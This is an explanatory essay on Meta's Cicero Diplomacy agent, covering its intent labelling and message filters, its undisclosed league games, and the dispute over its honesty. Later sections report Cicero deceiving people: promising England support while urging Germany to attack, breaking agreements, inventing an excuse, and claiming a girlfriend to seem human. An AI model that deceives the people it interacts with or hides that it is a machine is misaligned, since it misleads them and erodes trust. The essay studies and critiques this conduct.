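For training, the language model needed millions of human messages paired with the moves they were about. The orders the two players submitted at the end of the turn would be unreliable labels for these messages. If France promised support and then attacked, the promise would be paired with an attack, and a model trained on such pairs could learn to promise support whenever it planned to attack. Players also change their minds after sending a message, so even an honest promise may not match the final orders.

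The team therefore trained another model to predict players' orders from their conversations, and tried to remove deceptive turns from its training data. They used an early version of the dialogue model to estimate how likely someone was to open the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". They dropped the 5% of turns with the highest estimates and called the rest the "truthful" subset. No person checked these turns for lies, so "truthful" means only that they passed this filter.

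They then used this model to label every message. For each one, they gave the model only the conversation up to that message, followed by two invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders. These lines prompted the model to predict what the players would do if they stopped talking and acted on what they had just discussed, and the prediction became the intent label. Ideally, a false promise of support would get the label "support", so that the language model learned what the words meant rather than what the liar did.

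Brown and colleagues tested the labels on 194 messages that team members had matched with orders by hand. The simplest version included the right orders for 77% of them. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, the invented confirmations to 93%, and the truthful subset to 97%. The last step corrected the labels for only about eight messages, so the test is weak evidence of how well the filter removes lies.

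The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. The team started with a general model trained on internet text and trained it further on the webDiplomacy messages and their intent labels. The model also receives the board position, earlier orders, the sender's conversations with all six other players, and a rating of the sender's skill from 1 to 5. During play Cicero always sets this rating to 5, so the model imitates roughly the best fifth of players.

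Cicero's opening messages were weak because the model had no earlier conversation to imitate. Cicero now gives the model two example messages, written by Diplomacy experts and addressed to other players, as a guide to style. In a blind comparison, people preferred the resulting openings 73% of the time.

### How good the messages were

Two experts rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the model in 126 positions. They judged whether each message fitted the board, whether it fitted Cicero's plan and whether it was notably better than an average person's.

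| Version of the model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the board added | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With the board and intents (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Information about the board greatly reduced false statements about it, and intents did the most to make messages match the plan. Even so, 9 of Cicero's 126 unfiltered messages did not fit its plan and 16 did not fit the board. Both experts belonged to the Cicero team, though they did not know which version had written each message. They had chosen the positions because they were interesting, so the rates may differ in ordinary play.

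### Filtering out nonsense

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages a game, and a few foolish ones could lose it an ally. A bad message can also lead to more bad ones, because the language model imitates its own earlier style. The largest of Cicero's message filters, a group of 16 classifiers, screens for nonsense. The team trained these classifiers to distinguish real human messages from spoiled ones. Some spoiled messages had a wrong place name, such as Picardy instead of Paris, and others came from weaker language models that had no information about the board. Separate classifiers focused on mistakes with numbers and words like "can't", which the dialogue model often got wrong.

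Cicero discards a message if any one of the classifiers gives it a nonsense score above a set threshold. On 362 messages that experts had labelled, the classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsense. On the 1,448 messages that the team used to set the thresholds, they caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages. Only 348 of these messages were nonsense, so the classifiers must have rejected about 55% of the sensible ones.

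The filter rejected 53% of candidate messages in the team's league games, which is tolerable if the language model can generate replacements. The main danger was that the filter would favour bland replies such as "ok", which are rarely wrong. The team found that it shortened the median message by 7%, and by less than 2% among messages of at least 30 characters, so it does not seem to have removed most of the detail.

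### Checking that words match the plan

A message can make sense and still contradict Cicero's plan. To catch such messages, Cicero estimates the probability of its intended move with and without the message in the conversation. If adding the message lowers the probability by more than a small threshold, Cicero discards it. For example, if Cicero intends to attack Belgium and the language model writes, "I'll support you from Burgundy," the attack looks less likely, so Cicero should discard the message.

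The team tested this filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting the intent. The filter caught 13 of those, or 65%, which is a rough estimate because the sample was so small. It also removed 24% of the remaining messages, about 18 harmless ones for every contradiction it caught. An expert who reviewed five self-play games found that most of the messages the filter blocked were not clear contradictions, but thought the conversation was better without them.

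Like the intent, this check compares a message with Cicero's plan at the time of writing. It does not test whether the plan agrees with what Cicero promised the same player two minutes earlier. That agreement depends on the anchor, through the small bonus in the choice of move.

### Keeping damaging information back

Cicero can ruin a plan by telling the truth about it. If it intends to attack Belgium, for example, it should not tell England. The team compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who plans to play rock should not say so.

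Cicero uses a value filter to screen out messages that are likely to hurt its own plans. For each of eight candidate messages, it predicts how the recipient would act after reading it and estimates how well its own planned move would then score. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero removes the bottom three and chooses at random among the other five. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

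In 127 situations, human experts compared messages the filter had removed with ones it had accepted. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. The filter therefore helps, though experts often disagree with its choices.

The filter that scores messages also affects how open Cicero is. A frank warning of an attack would let the victim prepare, so it tends to score badly, and Cicero is more likely to send something vague or friendly. The matching filter makes an outright false denial less likely, but neither filter requires Cicero to mention the attack. The language model is also least dependable when writing about hostile plans. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people seldom state such plans honestly, which leaves the model few human examples to learn from.

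Simpler rules remove insults, repeated messages and runs of very short replies. They also block about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the model tended to invent details about its personal life or earlier games. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, 84.5% passed all these rules, and most of the rest failed because they were too short.

### Talking to six players at once

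A separate model, trained on human games, determines whether Cicero should write to a player. The best 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average, so imitating all players would have made Cicero too quiet. The team therefore added rules to make it write more. In the first two game years, for example, it tries to write to every player at the start of each turn. It also tries to write to a player whenever its first plan for the turn involves supporting them or attacking a common enemy with them.

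Cicero had to hold all six conversations at once during a five-minute negotiation period, so the team used one machine for each conversation and another to update Cicero's orders. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds. If every incoming message had restarted this work, Cicero might never have finished a reply, so a machine writing to one player stopped only when that player sent a message. A message to England could therefore rest on a plan that was a few seconds out of date if Germany had written in the meantime.

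Cicero's plan can differ more from its message if the plan changes after the message is sent. Suppose Cicero promises England support, then hears from Germany and changes its plan. The model that decides when to write takes the conversation and the board as input, but not Cicero's intents, so the change alone does not prompt a message to England. England may learn of it only when everyone reveals their orders. In the question-and-answer session, the team, again writing as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and sometimes changed its plan later. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that something so short-lived can hardly be called consistency.

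### What simulated games could not measure

The team also tried removing parts of Cicero and playing the result against six agents that imitate people. Each version played 280 games.

| Version of Cicero | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full version | 32.0% |
| Values learned from human games only | 25.8% |
| No messages sent | 13.7% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8% |
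| Rules for sending more messages | 50.4% |

Sending messages clearly helped, and so did the values from self-play. But Cicero did no worse without intents or nonsense filters, and the rules that made it send about four times as many messages raised its score more than any other change. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitation agents had learned to associate many friendly messages with an alliance, so they cooperated with whoever wrote most, almost regardless of content. The extra messages made little difference against six copies of Cicero, raising the score from 14.3% to 15.7%.

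These games are therefore a poor test of whether intents and filters make Cicero a better negotiator. The evidence for intents and filters comes from the experts' ratings, which measured the quality of single messages rather than their effect on a game. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) summarises later research with human players, which attributed Cicero's wins more to its strategy than to its communication.

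### The limits that Meta described

Some errors got past the filters. In a test game against a member of the team, Cicero, playing Austria, asked if Italy could move an army to Venice, and Italy said it was planning to. Cicero then wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". When Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested the move, Cicero replied, "In that case, we're all good!"

Cicero also can't plan to ask a question, explain a decision or reveal information at a useful moment, because an intent contains only moves. Its messages sometimes do these things, but only because the language model learned from people who did them.

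In the main paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn. It could discuss a long alliance, as people in its training data did, and it estimated a position's value by looking ahead to the final score. But it did not model how its messages might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. When Cicero considered breaking a promise to England, it took into account England's likely orders that turn and the position afterwards, but not whether England would believe its next promise. This account is hard to reconcile with Meta AI's announcement of the system, *CICERO* (2022), which says that Cicero can work out that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and then develop a strategy to win that player's favour.

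## Cicero's forty games against people who were not told, 2022

Simulated games had not shown how Cicero would do with human allies, so Meta entered it in a league of blitz games on webDiplomacy. From 19 August to 13 October 2022, it played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Nobody told the players that one of their opponents was a program.

Cicero played each game with six people. Each negotiation lasted five minutes, and no game took more than two hours. Players could not see each other's usernames during a game, so someone who met Cicero twice could not easily tell that they had.

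In the team's public Q&A, the account MetaAI_Official wrote that Meta had joined a league designed by members of the online Diplomacy community. Some players were new, and others had done well in tournaments elsewhere. The account also credited much of the event's organisation to "Markus", apparently the co-author Markus Zijlstra, so the league was not entirely independent of the team.

### How strong the result was

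Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its human opponents averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as more than double, but Cicero's score determines its opponents' average. The seven players' scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's 25.8% left 74.2% for the other six, an average of 12.4% each. An average player would have scored one seventh of the total, or 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

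Cicero's rank depends on which players the comparison includes. The first three rows below come from the list of scores Brown and colleagues published.

| Players compared | Cicero's place |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10th of 83 |
| Those with more than one game | 4th of 46 |
| Those with five or more games | 2nd of 19 |
| Entrants in an eight-game tournament within the league | 1st of 21 |

Meta's headline claim, that Cicero ranked in the top 10%, refers to the second row. Leaving out people who played once is reasonable, because a single lucky game can put them at the top. Six of the nine people above Cicero in the full list had played only one game. But the remaining field is small, and most people in it played only a few games.

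In the Diplodocus tournament, each agent's score had a margin of error of about 4 points over 50 games. Cicero played 40 games, so its margin is probably slightly larger. It scored 11.5 points above an equal share, well outside that margin, so it was almost certainly better than the average player in this league. Its exact rank is much less certain, because the only regular player above it averaged 35.1% over 11 games and the next one below averaged 24.5% over six. A few different results could have changed the order of all three.

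The tournament win is even weaker evidence. The organisers ranked players by the average of their best three games and let nobody play more than six. Someone who played six games could therefore drop the worst three, an advantage over anyone who played only three. Only six of the 21 entrants played five or more games.

Cicero did much better than even the regular players, so newcomers do not account for all of its lead. The 18 people who played five or more games filled 129 of the 240 human seats and averaged 14.4%, against 10.0% for everyone else. The regulars' skill is harder to judge. In the MetaAI_Official thread, a league player who had outscored Cicero twice and lost to it once described a wide range of skill. This player thought nobody in those games ranked among the very best, though some people who had helped design and test the format were "pretty good".

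The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* made a similar point for general readers, noting that about a tenth of the people did better than Cicero, whereas the best Go programs now beat every human. The league results support the claim that Cicero was a strong player in fast online games. They provide little evidence about how it would play against experts, because few if any took part.

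### A format that suited a machine

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who also plays Diplomacy, argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022) that the format gave Cicero several advantages. Online players value partners who write to them often and in detail, but a person has limited time for six conversations. People also tend to become curt with someone they are about to attack, and experienced players notice. Cicero could keep writing to everyone, including its next target.

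Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. A full game has 16 five-minute negotiation periods, so this is about 18 messages per period, or one every 16 seconds. Mowshowitz expected Cicero to do worse with more time, and did not expect it to do well at the world championships. He based both predictions largely on a video of one game between a person and six copies of Cicero.

Bakhtin and colleagues also thought that longer negotiations would be harder for Cicero, since players then discuss their plans in more detail. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's essay suspected that the team had chosen blitz because the language model could not stay coherent for longer. The league results don't show how Cicero would have handled longer negotiations, because every game used the same short periods.

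Hiding Cicero's identity may also have helped it. Players are warier of betraying an ally who might retaliate, so the fear of revenge gives everyone some protection. Mowshowitz argues that Cicero had this protection even though it mostly pursued its own score instead of revenge, because opponents assumed it might hold a grudge like a person. The human player in the video knew that all six opponents were bots. He recovered from a bad start partly by attacking whenever he saw an opening, since he expected little retaliation. League players might have learned to do the same if they had known which power Cicero controlled.

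### How much the talking helped

Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that the original work leaves unclear whether Cicero scored well because it negotiated well or because it chose good moves. The support orders in the league games provide some evidence. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero finally gave with the ones it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had written a message. They also worked out what Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have ordered in the same positions.

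| Average per game | Supports given to other players | Supported moves that the partner really made | Supports that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, final orders | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cicero, before the turn's messages | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Diplodocus | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The last two columns include support both given and received. The middle column counts only support for moves, and shows how often two players' orders matched. For example, French support for an English move into the Ruhr counts only if England does move there.

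Talking seems to have helped Cicero coordinate. Its final orders included about a quarter more matched moves than its orders before the messages. The comparison is imperfect because both cases used the same orders from the other players, who wrote them after talking to Cicero.

People coordinated better than Cicero, with about a third more matched moves per game, yet on average they scored less than half as much. Cicero's advantage therefore probably came largely from choosing better moves, with conversation good enough to keep some allies. Playing a silent version of Cicero against the same people would have tested this more directly.

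### Two conversations from test games

Bakhtin and colleagues present two conversations as examples of successful negotiation. Both took place in test games against members of the Meta team, outside the league.

In the first, Cicero played Austria. Italy asked whether it should attack Turkey or head west. Cicero replied that either could work, but suggested a Lepanto, a well-known plan in which Italy attacks Turkey by sea. It said Turkey's heavy commitment against Russia made the plan "really really strong". Italy was willing but said it would need Austria's help in 1902, which Cicero said it would be happy to give.

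The proposal gave Italy a target that was busy elsewhere and Austria a neighbour whose units were heading away from Austrian centres. Cicero also let Italy name its condition before they agreed. But the promised help was for the following year, and Cicero planned only one turn at a time.

In the second conversation, Turkey demanded Tunis from Cicero, which was playing France. Cicero said it would work with Turkey but needed Tunis for now. Turkey refused. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead, which Turkey called "impossible targets". Cicero replied that Turkey's fleet in Greece could move to the Ionian Sea while the fleet already there moved to the Tyrrhenian Sea, next to Rome. It said Turkey could then take Rome in the fall, and Austria would collapse. Turkey conceded that Cicero was right.

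Cicero, playing France, offered a substitute rather than just repeating its demand. When Turkey objected that the substitute was out of reach, Cicero showed a way to get there. Turkey could check each step on the board without trusting France, though it still had to trust France not to attack in the meantime. This kind of argument is useful between players who have reason to doubt each other.

The two conversations show what Cicero could do at its best. The team chose them as successes, and the human players in them had helped build Cicero. Gizmodo's *Meta's 'Cicero' AI Trounced Humans at Diplomacy Without Revealing Its True Identity* described the second conversation right after the league results, without mentioning that the player who changed their mind was a member of the team. The published excerpts also stop before the orders, so they do not show whether the fleets moved after Turkey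 said it agreed.

### Whether anyone noticed

Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero passed as a human player in all 40 games, because no message during a game indicated that a player believed an opponent was an AI. After one game, a player mentioned in the chat that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead other players to identify Cicero as an AI.

Nobody asked the players during the league whether they thought an opponent was a machine, so their silence is weak evidence about what they believed. A player with a suspicion had little reason to announce it. If the suspected machine was an ally, saying so might have ended the alliance, and if it was an enemy, the player had more urgent messages to write in the five minutes available. Some players may have wondered about an odd message and moved on. The one player known to have suspected something mentioned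 it only after the game.

Most players probably took Cicero for a person. USC ICT's *Meta's algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game* reported that they mostly assumed so, and people who join a league normally expect to play against people. But assuming an opponent is human without any reason to doubt it is different from deciding so after looking for signs of a machine. In Meta's silent games, some players had looked for such signs because they knew a program was playing. Wongkamjan and colleagues later asked people to identify Cicero in games with messages.

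Players in the league also had few chances to gather evidence that Cicero was a machine. They met it about three times on average, and 37 of the 82 met it only once. Because usernames were hidden, they could not easily connect a strange remark in one game with a similar one in the next.

Cicero's filters removed some likely clues that it was a machine, such as invented remarks about its personal life. Brown and colleagues also recognised that unnatural message timing might give it away. The team made Cicero wait at least 15 seconds before sending a message, but did so because the model that scheduled messages often chose times too close to the deadline.

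Some errors still got through. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect they did not give Cicero away because players were under time pressure and people occasionally make the same mistakes. A player holding six conversations at once may mix up Picardy and Paris or forget who proposed a move.

Both explanations are plausible, and the team tested neither. If time pressure hid the errors, players in slower games, with a day to reread each message, should catch many more of them. Extra time would matter less if the errors looked like human mistakes, at least until the same player had made several.

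### Why Meta did not tell the players

Brown and colleagues kept Cicero's presence secret to find out whether it could pass as a human and to keep players from favouring or shunning it because it was a machine. Earlier research had found that people behave differently towards artificial conversation partners, and the team expected this to matter even more in a study designed to compare Cicero with people.

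The first reason is strong, because a study cannot measure whether people spontaneously take a program for a person after telling them to expect a program. The second is weaker because it depends on what the score is meant to represent. Disclosure does distort a measure of how well Cicero negotiates when everyone treats it as a person. But if the score is meant to show how well Cicero would do among people who know what it is, their suspicion is part of what the study should measure.

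Meta had been more open in an earlier event, where people signed up to play fast, silent games against a bot. In the webDiplomacy forum thread *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, one player remarked halfway through that the bot seemed "way different (and weaker)". A poster speaking for the organisers explained only at the end that they had swapped in other programs for comparison.

Meta could have made a similar arrangement for Cicero by asking people, when they joined the league, to accept that some games might include an AI and that nobody would say which. Some players would then have looked for the AI, which would have undermined part of what the team wanted, but anyone who objected could have stayed out.

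### What the website had told them

webDiplomacy gave players some warning by stating in its general notice about AI research that certain game modes let users play against AI agents. cbrew (2022), in *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed*, makes the stronger claim that the site's terms of service warned players they might face an automated opponent.

In an undated post on webDiplomacy, the site's owner told users that the site had been working with outside groups on Diplomacy AI and that Meta's research group was paying for a redesign of the site. The owner also invited users to try the bots on a page for creating bot games. But all the research papers listed in the post concern silent play, and the bots it describes are ones that users choose to play against. A careful reader would have known that the site hosted AI research but could still have assumed that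 everyone in an ordinary league game was a person.

The site also supplied players' messages, which Cicero read through a connection that removed personal information during the games. webDiplomacy had tested the same automatic redaction on 100 games that people had redacted by hand, and it caught everything they had removed. Brown and colleagues say that only the research team had access to the message data from webDiplomacy, and that Meta would not release it. These steps lowered the risk to players' privacy, but they did not give players a choice about taking part.

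### Debriefing and the players' reactions

After the last game, Meta told the participants about Cicero, asked for their consent to publish their conversations with it, and offered them ways to contact the researchers directly. Because the conversations had already happened, players could refuse to have them published but could no longer decline to take part in them.

Few reactions from the players are on record. The league player in the MetaAI_Official thread discussed the standard of play and did not complain about the secrecy. In the same thread, a team member who signed as "AG" reported personal feedback that players had found the event fun. These two comments, one of them second-hand from the organisers, are not enough to establish how 82 people felt. Players who were annoyed by the secrecy might not have joined a friendly question-and-answer session with the team.

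### The comparison with Reddit

In 2025 another undisclosed experiment caused a much stronger reaction. Researchers had used AI to write comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the users did not know about the experiment and had not consented to it. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written posts, but the researchers did not tell the moderators until March. They defended the study as important enough to justify breaking the rules.

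The moderators complained to the University of Zurich and asked for a public apology, disciplinary action against the researchers and a commitment not to publish the research. Simon Willison, who examined the comments on his weblog, found that the program had invented life stories for half a dozen fictitious people, including a family history of immigration used to support an argument.

Trott objects in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that scientists developed their standards on consent over decades, in response to serious abuses, and should answer for ignoring them. This objection applies almost as strongly to Cicero's league. Informed consent means people know what they are agreeing to before they take part, but Meta's players learned of the experiment afterwards, and their later consent covered only publication.

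The Cicero games and the Reddit experiment differ more in what the hosts knew and in how the deception could affect people. webDiplomacy worked with Meta and provided the connection that Cicero used, whereas the Reddit team did not tell the forum's moderators beforehand. Cicero's messages were meant to influence where players moved their armies for an evening, while the Reddit program's messages were meant to change what people thought about real issues and used false personal experience to do it.

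Diplomacy players have also agreed to a game in which others may lie to them, which is probably the best defence of Meta's choice. But they accept lies about moves and loyalties because everyone plays by the same rules and can lie back. They have not obviously accepted being misled about whether an opponent is a person. The league did ask them to play without knowing who their opponents were, since it hid usernames, but that is quite different from hiding whether an opponent is human.

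Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* puts the harm differently. People can ask another person what they want, assess their motives and decide whether to trust them, but they do not know why a program writes what it writes. The main motive in Diplomacy is plain, since everybody wants centres, but less obvious motives also matter. A player deciding whether to betray an ally uses experience with people to judge whether the ally will seek revenge. That experience may have been a poor guide to Cicero for players in the league.

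The Reddit experiment was much worse overall, because Meta's players probably suffered only slight harm and the team told them the truth afterward. But the low stakes do not explain why the team could not have asked players for some form of general consent at the start.

### What the law requires

Brown and colleagues warned that others might use similar methods to manipulate people, for example to defraud them. They called for more research on safeguards before anyone used such systems outside a game, and cited a 2018 Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves in commercial or political uses. A research team's entry in a board game league does not fall into either category.

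Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is broader. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The rule exempts cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, which it would not have been in Cicero's league. Under the Act as adopted, the duty applies from 2 August 2026.

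The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Cicero would probably have qualified, so a research team might be able to run the same league without telling the players, subject to its own ethical review. A games company that offered Cicero as an opponent to European customers would have to tell them. Article 50 does not specify whether the company could say only that one of six opponents is an AI or would have to say which one.

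## The dispute over whether Cicero was honest, 2022–2024

Meta hid from the league's players that Cicero was a machine, but said afterwards that Cicero had mostly been honest with them. In 2023, critics who had read the game transcripts called Cicero an expert liar. The two sides disagree more about how to describe Cicero's messages than about their content. "Deception" can refer to several kinds of conduct, and Cicero's design prevents some of them much better than others.

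### What Meta claimed

The main paper makes a limited claim about Cicero's honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's messages to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In the next paragraph they acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Mike Lewis, one of the Cicero paper's authors, wrote on Twitter that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but that "sometimes it changes its mind...", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. In a public Q&A in December 2022, MetaAI_Official likewise wrote that Cicero might change its mind but did not intentionally lie to mislead anyone.

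These statements cover only what Cicero intends when it writes a message, not whether it will keep its word. Some press coverage claimed that it does. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reported that the designers had made Cicero "totally honest". In The Conversation, the computer scientist Toby Walsh wrote that Diplomacy players often go back on their deals, but that Cicero does not and "always plays straight". Meta AI's page about the system promoted honesty as one of Cicero's strengths as a player.

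### The examples from the transcripts

In *AI Deception*, Peter Park and four colleagues checked Meta's claims against transcripts from the Cicero experiment. They call a system deceptive if it regularly causes others to hold false beliefs to achieve some end other than telling the truth. This definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They judge the system by whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human.

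Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. *We need to talk about Cicero* goes through the same messages in order. Cicero asks Germany which of them should move to the North Sea, agrees to support England there, and then tells Germany to make the move, adding that England thinks it has Cicero's support.

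Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before making its promise to England. In a popular article for The Conversation, *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, they go further and write that Cicero approached Germany with a plan to trick England into leaving itself open. But Cicero's opening question, about who should take the North Sea, showed a plan to attack England and not yet a plan to trick it.

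The other examples in *AI Deception* involve broken alliances and an invented excuse. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area free of units, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero was playing Austria and attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

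After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this reply may have helped Cicero by making the player more confident that Cicero was human. They cite Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, for the example, so at least one member of the team had been open about it.

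The case against Meta rests on what Cicero said and did, not on what was happening inside the program. England and Russia could see only its messages and moves, and its promises did not protect them. If a person had told Germany that England was relying on a promise of support, and then urged Germany to attack, the other players would have called that person a liar.

The examples are selected, however. Park and colleagues report finding many more and write that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies", but they do not count how many commitments it made or what share it broke. A few bad cases among 5,277 messages cannot refute the claim that Cicero was "largely" honest. They are much better evidence against stronger claims, such as Walsh's statement that Cicero does not go back on its deals. Park and colleagues also note that Cicero finished the North Sea game with more than twice as many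 territories as the runner-up, and say its deception helped, though a single win cannot show how much.

### Four kinds of conduct

Nobody can say whether Cicero believed what it wrote, so the ordinary definition of a lie is hard to apply. The nearest substitute for a belief about its future moves is its plan when it sent the message. If we use that plan instead, the examples could involve four different things.

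| Conduct | What the design does about it | What a log would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A statement contradicts Cicero's plan at the time | Tries to prevent it, but misses some cases | The orders Cicero planned when it sent the message |
| Cicero drops a promise when its plan changes | Permits it | The planned orders before and after the change |
| Cicero makes a false remark with no plan behind it | Blocks certain words and phrases | That no planned order had any bearing on the remark |
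| Cicero stays silent about a hostile plan | Permits it, and sometimes favours it | A planned attack, and any warnings that the filters removed |

Meta put most of its effort into the first problem, using intents and the filter that compared each message with the plan. Brown and colleagues report that the filter rejected about 19% of the messages Cicero generated in live games. In the team's test of 1,013 messages, it missed seven of the 20 that contradicted the plan.

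If these rates held in the league, just under 1% of Cicero's messages would have contradicted its plan, or about 50 messages in 40 games. The estimate rises to about 180 if it starts from the higher rate in the experts' ratings, where 9 of 126 unfiltered messages did not fit the plan. Both estimates are rough because neither test used league messages, and many of the contradictions would be harmless slips, such as naming the wrong province. With either total, Meta could call Cicero largely honest and critics could still find plenty of contradictions.

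Park and colleagues also say that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, which overstates how much the training promoted honesty. Meta used that subset to train the model that labelled messages with intents. The dialogue model learned from nearly all the messages, including the lies, so its honesty depended on the planner giving it the real plan.

### Did Cicero plan to trick England?

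The North Sea messages could fit either of the first two rows in the table. Cicero's planned orders may still have helped Germany when it promised to support England, in which case the promise contradicted the plan and the filter failed to catch it. Or Cicero may have switched to a plan that did support England, then switched back after another message from Germany. Cicero replanned after every message, so two changes in five minutes were quite possible.

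Park and colleagues are too quick to rule out a change of mind. The order of the messages shows that Cicero discussed an attack before it made the promise, but not what it planned when it made the promise. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that the plan could have changed between messages, but calls this a hair-splitting defence because the messages and moves still worked as a deception.

The most damaging detail is Cicero's remark to Germany that England thought it had Cicero's support. A person who wrote this would be admitting to knowingly exploiting a false belief. Cicero's language model had both conversations as input when it wrote to Germany, so it could have produced the remark by describing what it had told England earlier. In that case, the remark would not show that the promise was a premeditated deception, but it still made England's false belief part of the argument for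 attacking.

Establishing premeditation from a log would require not only a contradiction but also evidence that Cicero chose the promise because of its expected effect on England. Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn, so it could not plan a series of messages to win England's trust and later exploit it.

Cicero could favour individual messages for their effects, because its value filter scored each one by the recipient's likely response. Brown and colleagues explain that this calculation assumes the recipient does not know Cicero's plan. A reassuring message that led England to leave a province unguarded could therefore score better than a frank one. The filter acted rarely and removed only the worst candidates, so it was not searching for the most effective lie. But it favoured messages that produced useful behaviour, whether or not they left the recipient with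 accurate beliefs. This is closer to the definition of deception in *AI Deception* than Meta's description of Cicero as honest suggests.

### Promises about later turns

The broken alliances fit the second row of the table better. Cicero agreed to the demilitarised zone before it proposed the attack on England, so it may simply have changed its plan. The proposal itself did not break the commitment. Cicero's orders would show whether it then entered the zone.

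Agreements like these also show a limit in Meta's idea of honesty. A player who accepts a demilitarised zone or a non-aggression pact usually expects it to last for several turns, but Cicero planned only the current turn. So when Cicero agreed to a lasting peace, it had no long-term plan that the agreement could match or contradict. A reader quoted in *We need to talk about Cicero* similarly suggests that a promise to keep Galicia demilitarised may only be what successful players tend to write in that position.

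Jonathan May, a co-author of the later study of Cicero's play with people, told USC Viterbi more bluntly that Cicero says things Diplomacy players have said before and that "it's not reflective of what it's actually doing." This is a fair description of promises about the more distant future, but it is too sweeping for messages about the current turn, since adding intents made the dialogue model's messages fit Cicero's plan more often.

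It is also unclear whether Cicero's explanation to Russia gave its real reason for attacking. Park and colleagues describe the message as Cicero explaining its deception, but Cicero wrote that it had expected to be betrayed. This could be true, because the planner predicts other players' attacks and may strike first. But intents contain only moves, so the planner had no way to pass its reasons to the language model, which may have written what people usually write when an ally asks why they attacked. A record of Cicero's predictions for that turn would show whether the explanation was accurate. If Cicero gave a Russian attack a high probability, it was, even if only by luck.

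### An invented girlfriend and an unspoken attack

Cicero's remark about a girlfriend was false but probably unplanned. Its planner handled orders for armies and fleets and did not represent any advantage in seeming human. The language model tended to invent such personal details, and the list of blocked phrases did not stop them all.

The remark still counts as deception under the definition in *AI Deception*, which covers systems that produce falsehoods by imitating text. It also protected the player's false belief that they were talking to a person, which mattered more than any promise about the North Sea. Meta had chosen to leave players with that belief, so the fault lies more with the experiment than with Cicero's planning. Better filters could have made Cicero say nothing about its absence, but the player would still not have known it was a machine.

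Silence about an attack is harder to criticise when Cicero has made no promise, because Diplomacy players do not normally warn their victims. If Cicero told England that it would help, then changed its plan and said nothing, England went on relying on the promise and ended up in the same position as if Cicero had lied. Meta's account allows each step, since the message was sincere when Cicero sent it and the silence was not a lie.

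*We need to talk about Cicero* illustrates this with two people who plan to rent a flat together. In one version, one of them has already signed for another flat but keeps pretending to go along with the plan. In the other, one of them sincerely agrees but backs out after getting a dream job offer in a different town. Most people would forgive the second flatmate, especially if they gave prompt notice. The essay therefore objects to the rule in *AI Deception* that an honest commitment must always be kept, since people sometimes have good reasons to back out. But it argues that Cicero should not be excused in the same way, because the agent did not warn the players who were relying on it.

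The fairest standard for judging Cicero seems to be whether it told players when it dropped a promise. Meta was right that changing a plan is different from lying, but the difference matters little to a partner who learns of the change only when everyone reveals their orders. Requiring Cicero to tell players when it dropped a promise would have addressed much of the criticism. It would also have lowered Cicero's score, because the warning would have given the other player time to prepare. Cicero's planning gave past promises very little weight, and giving them more would have been another remedy with its own drawback.

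### What the records can settle

Meta released data files and visualisations for the games Cicero played, with some material redacted, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The messages and orders can show which commitments Cicero broke, but not what it planned when it made them.

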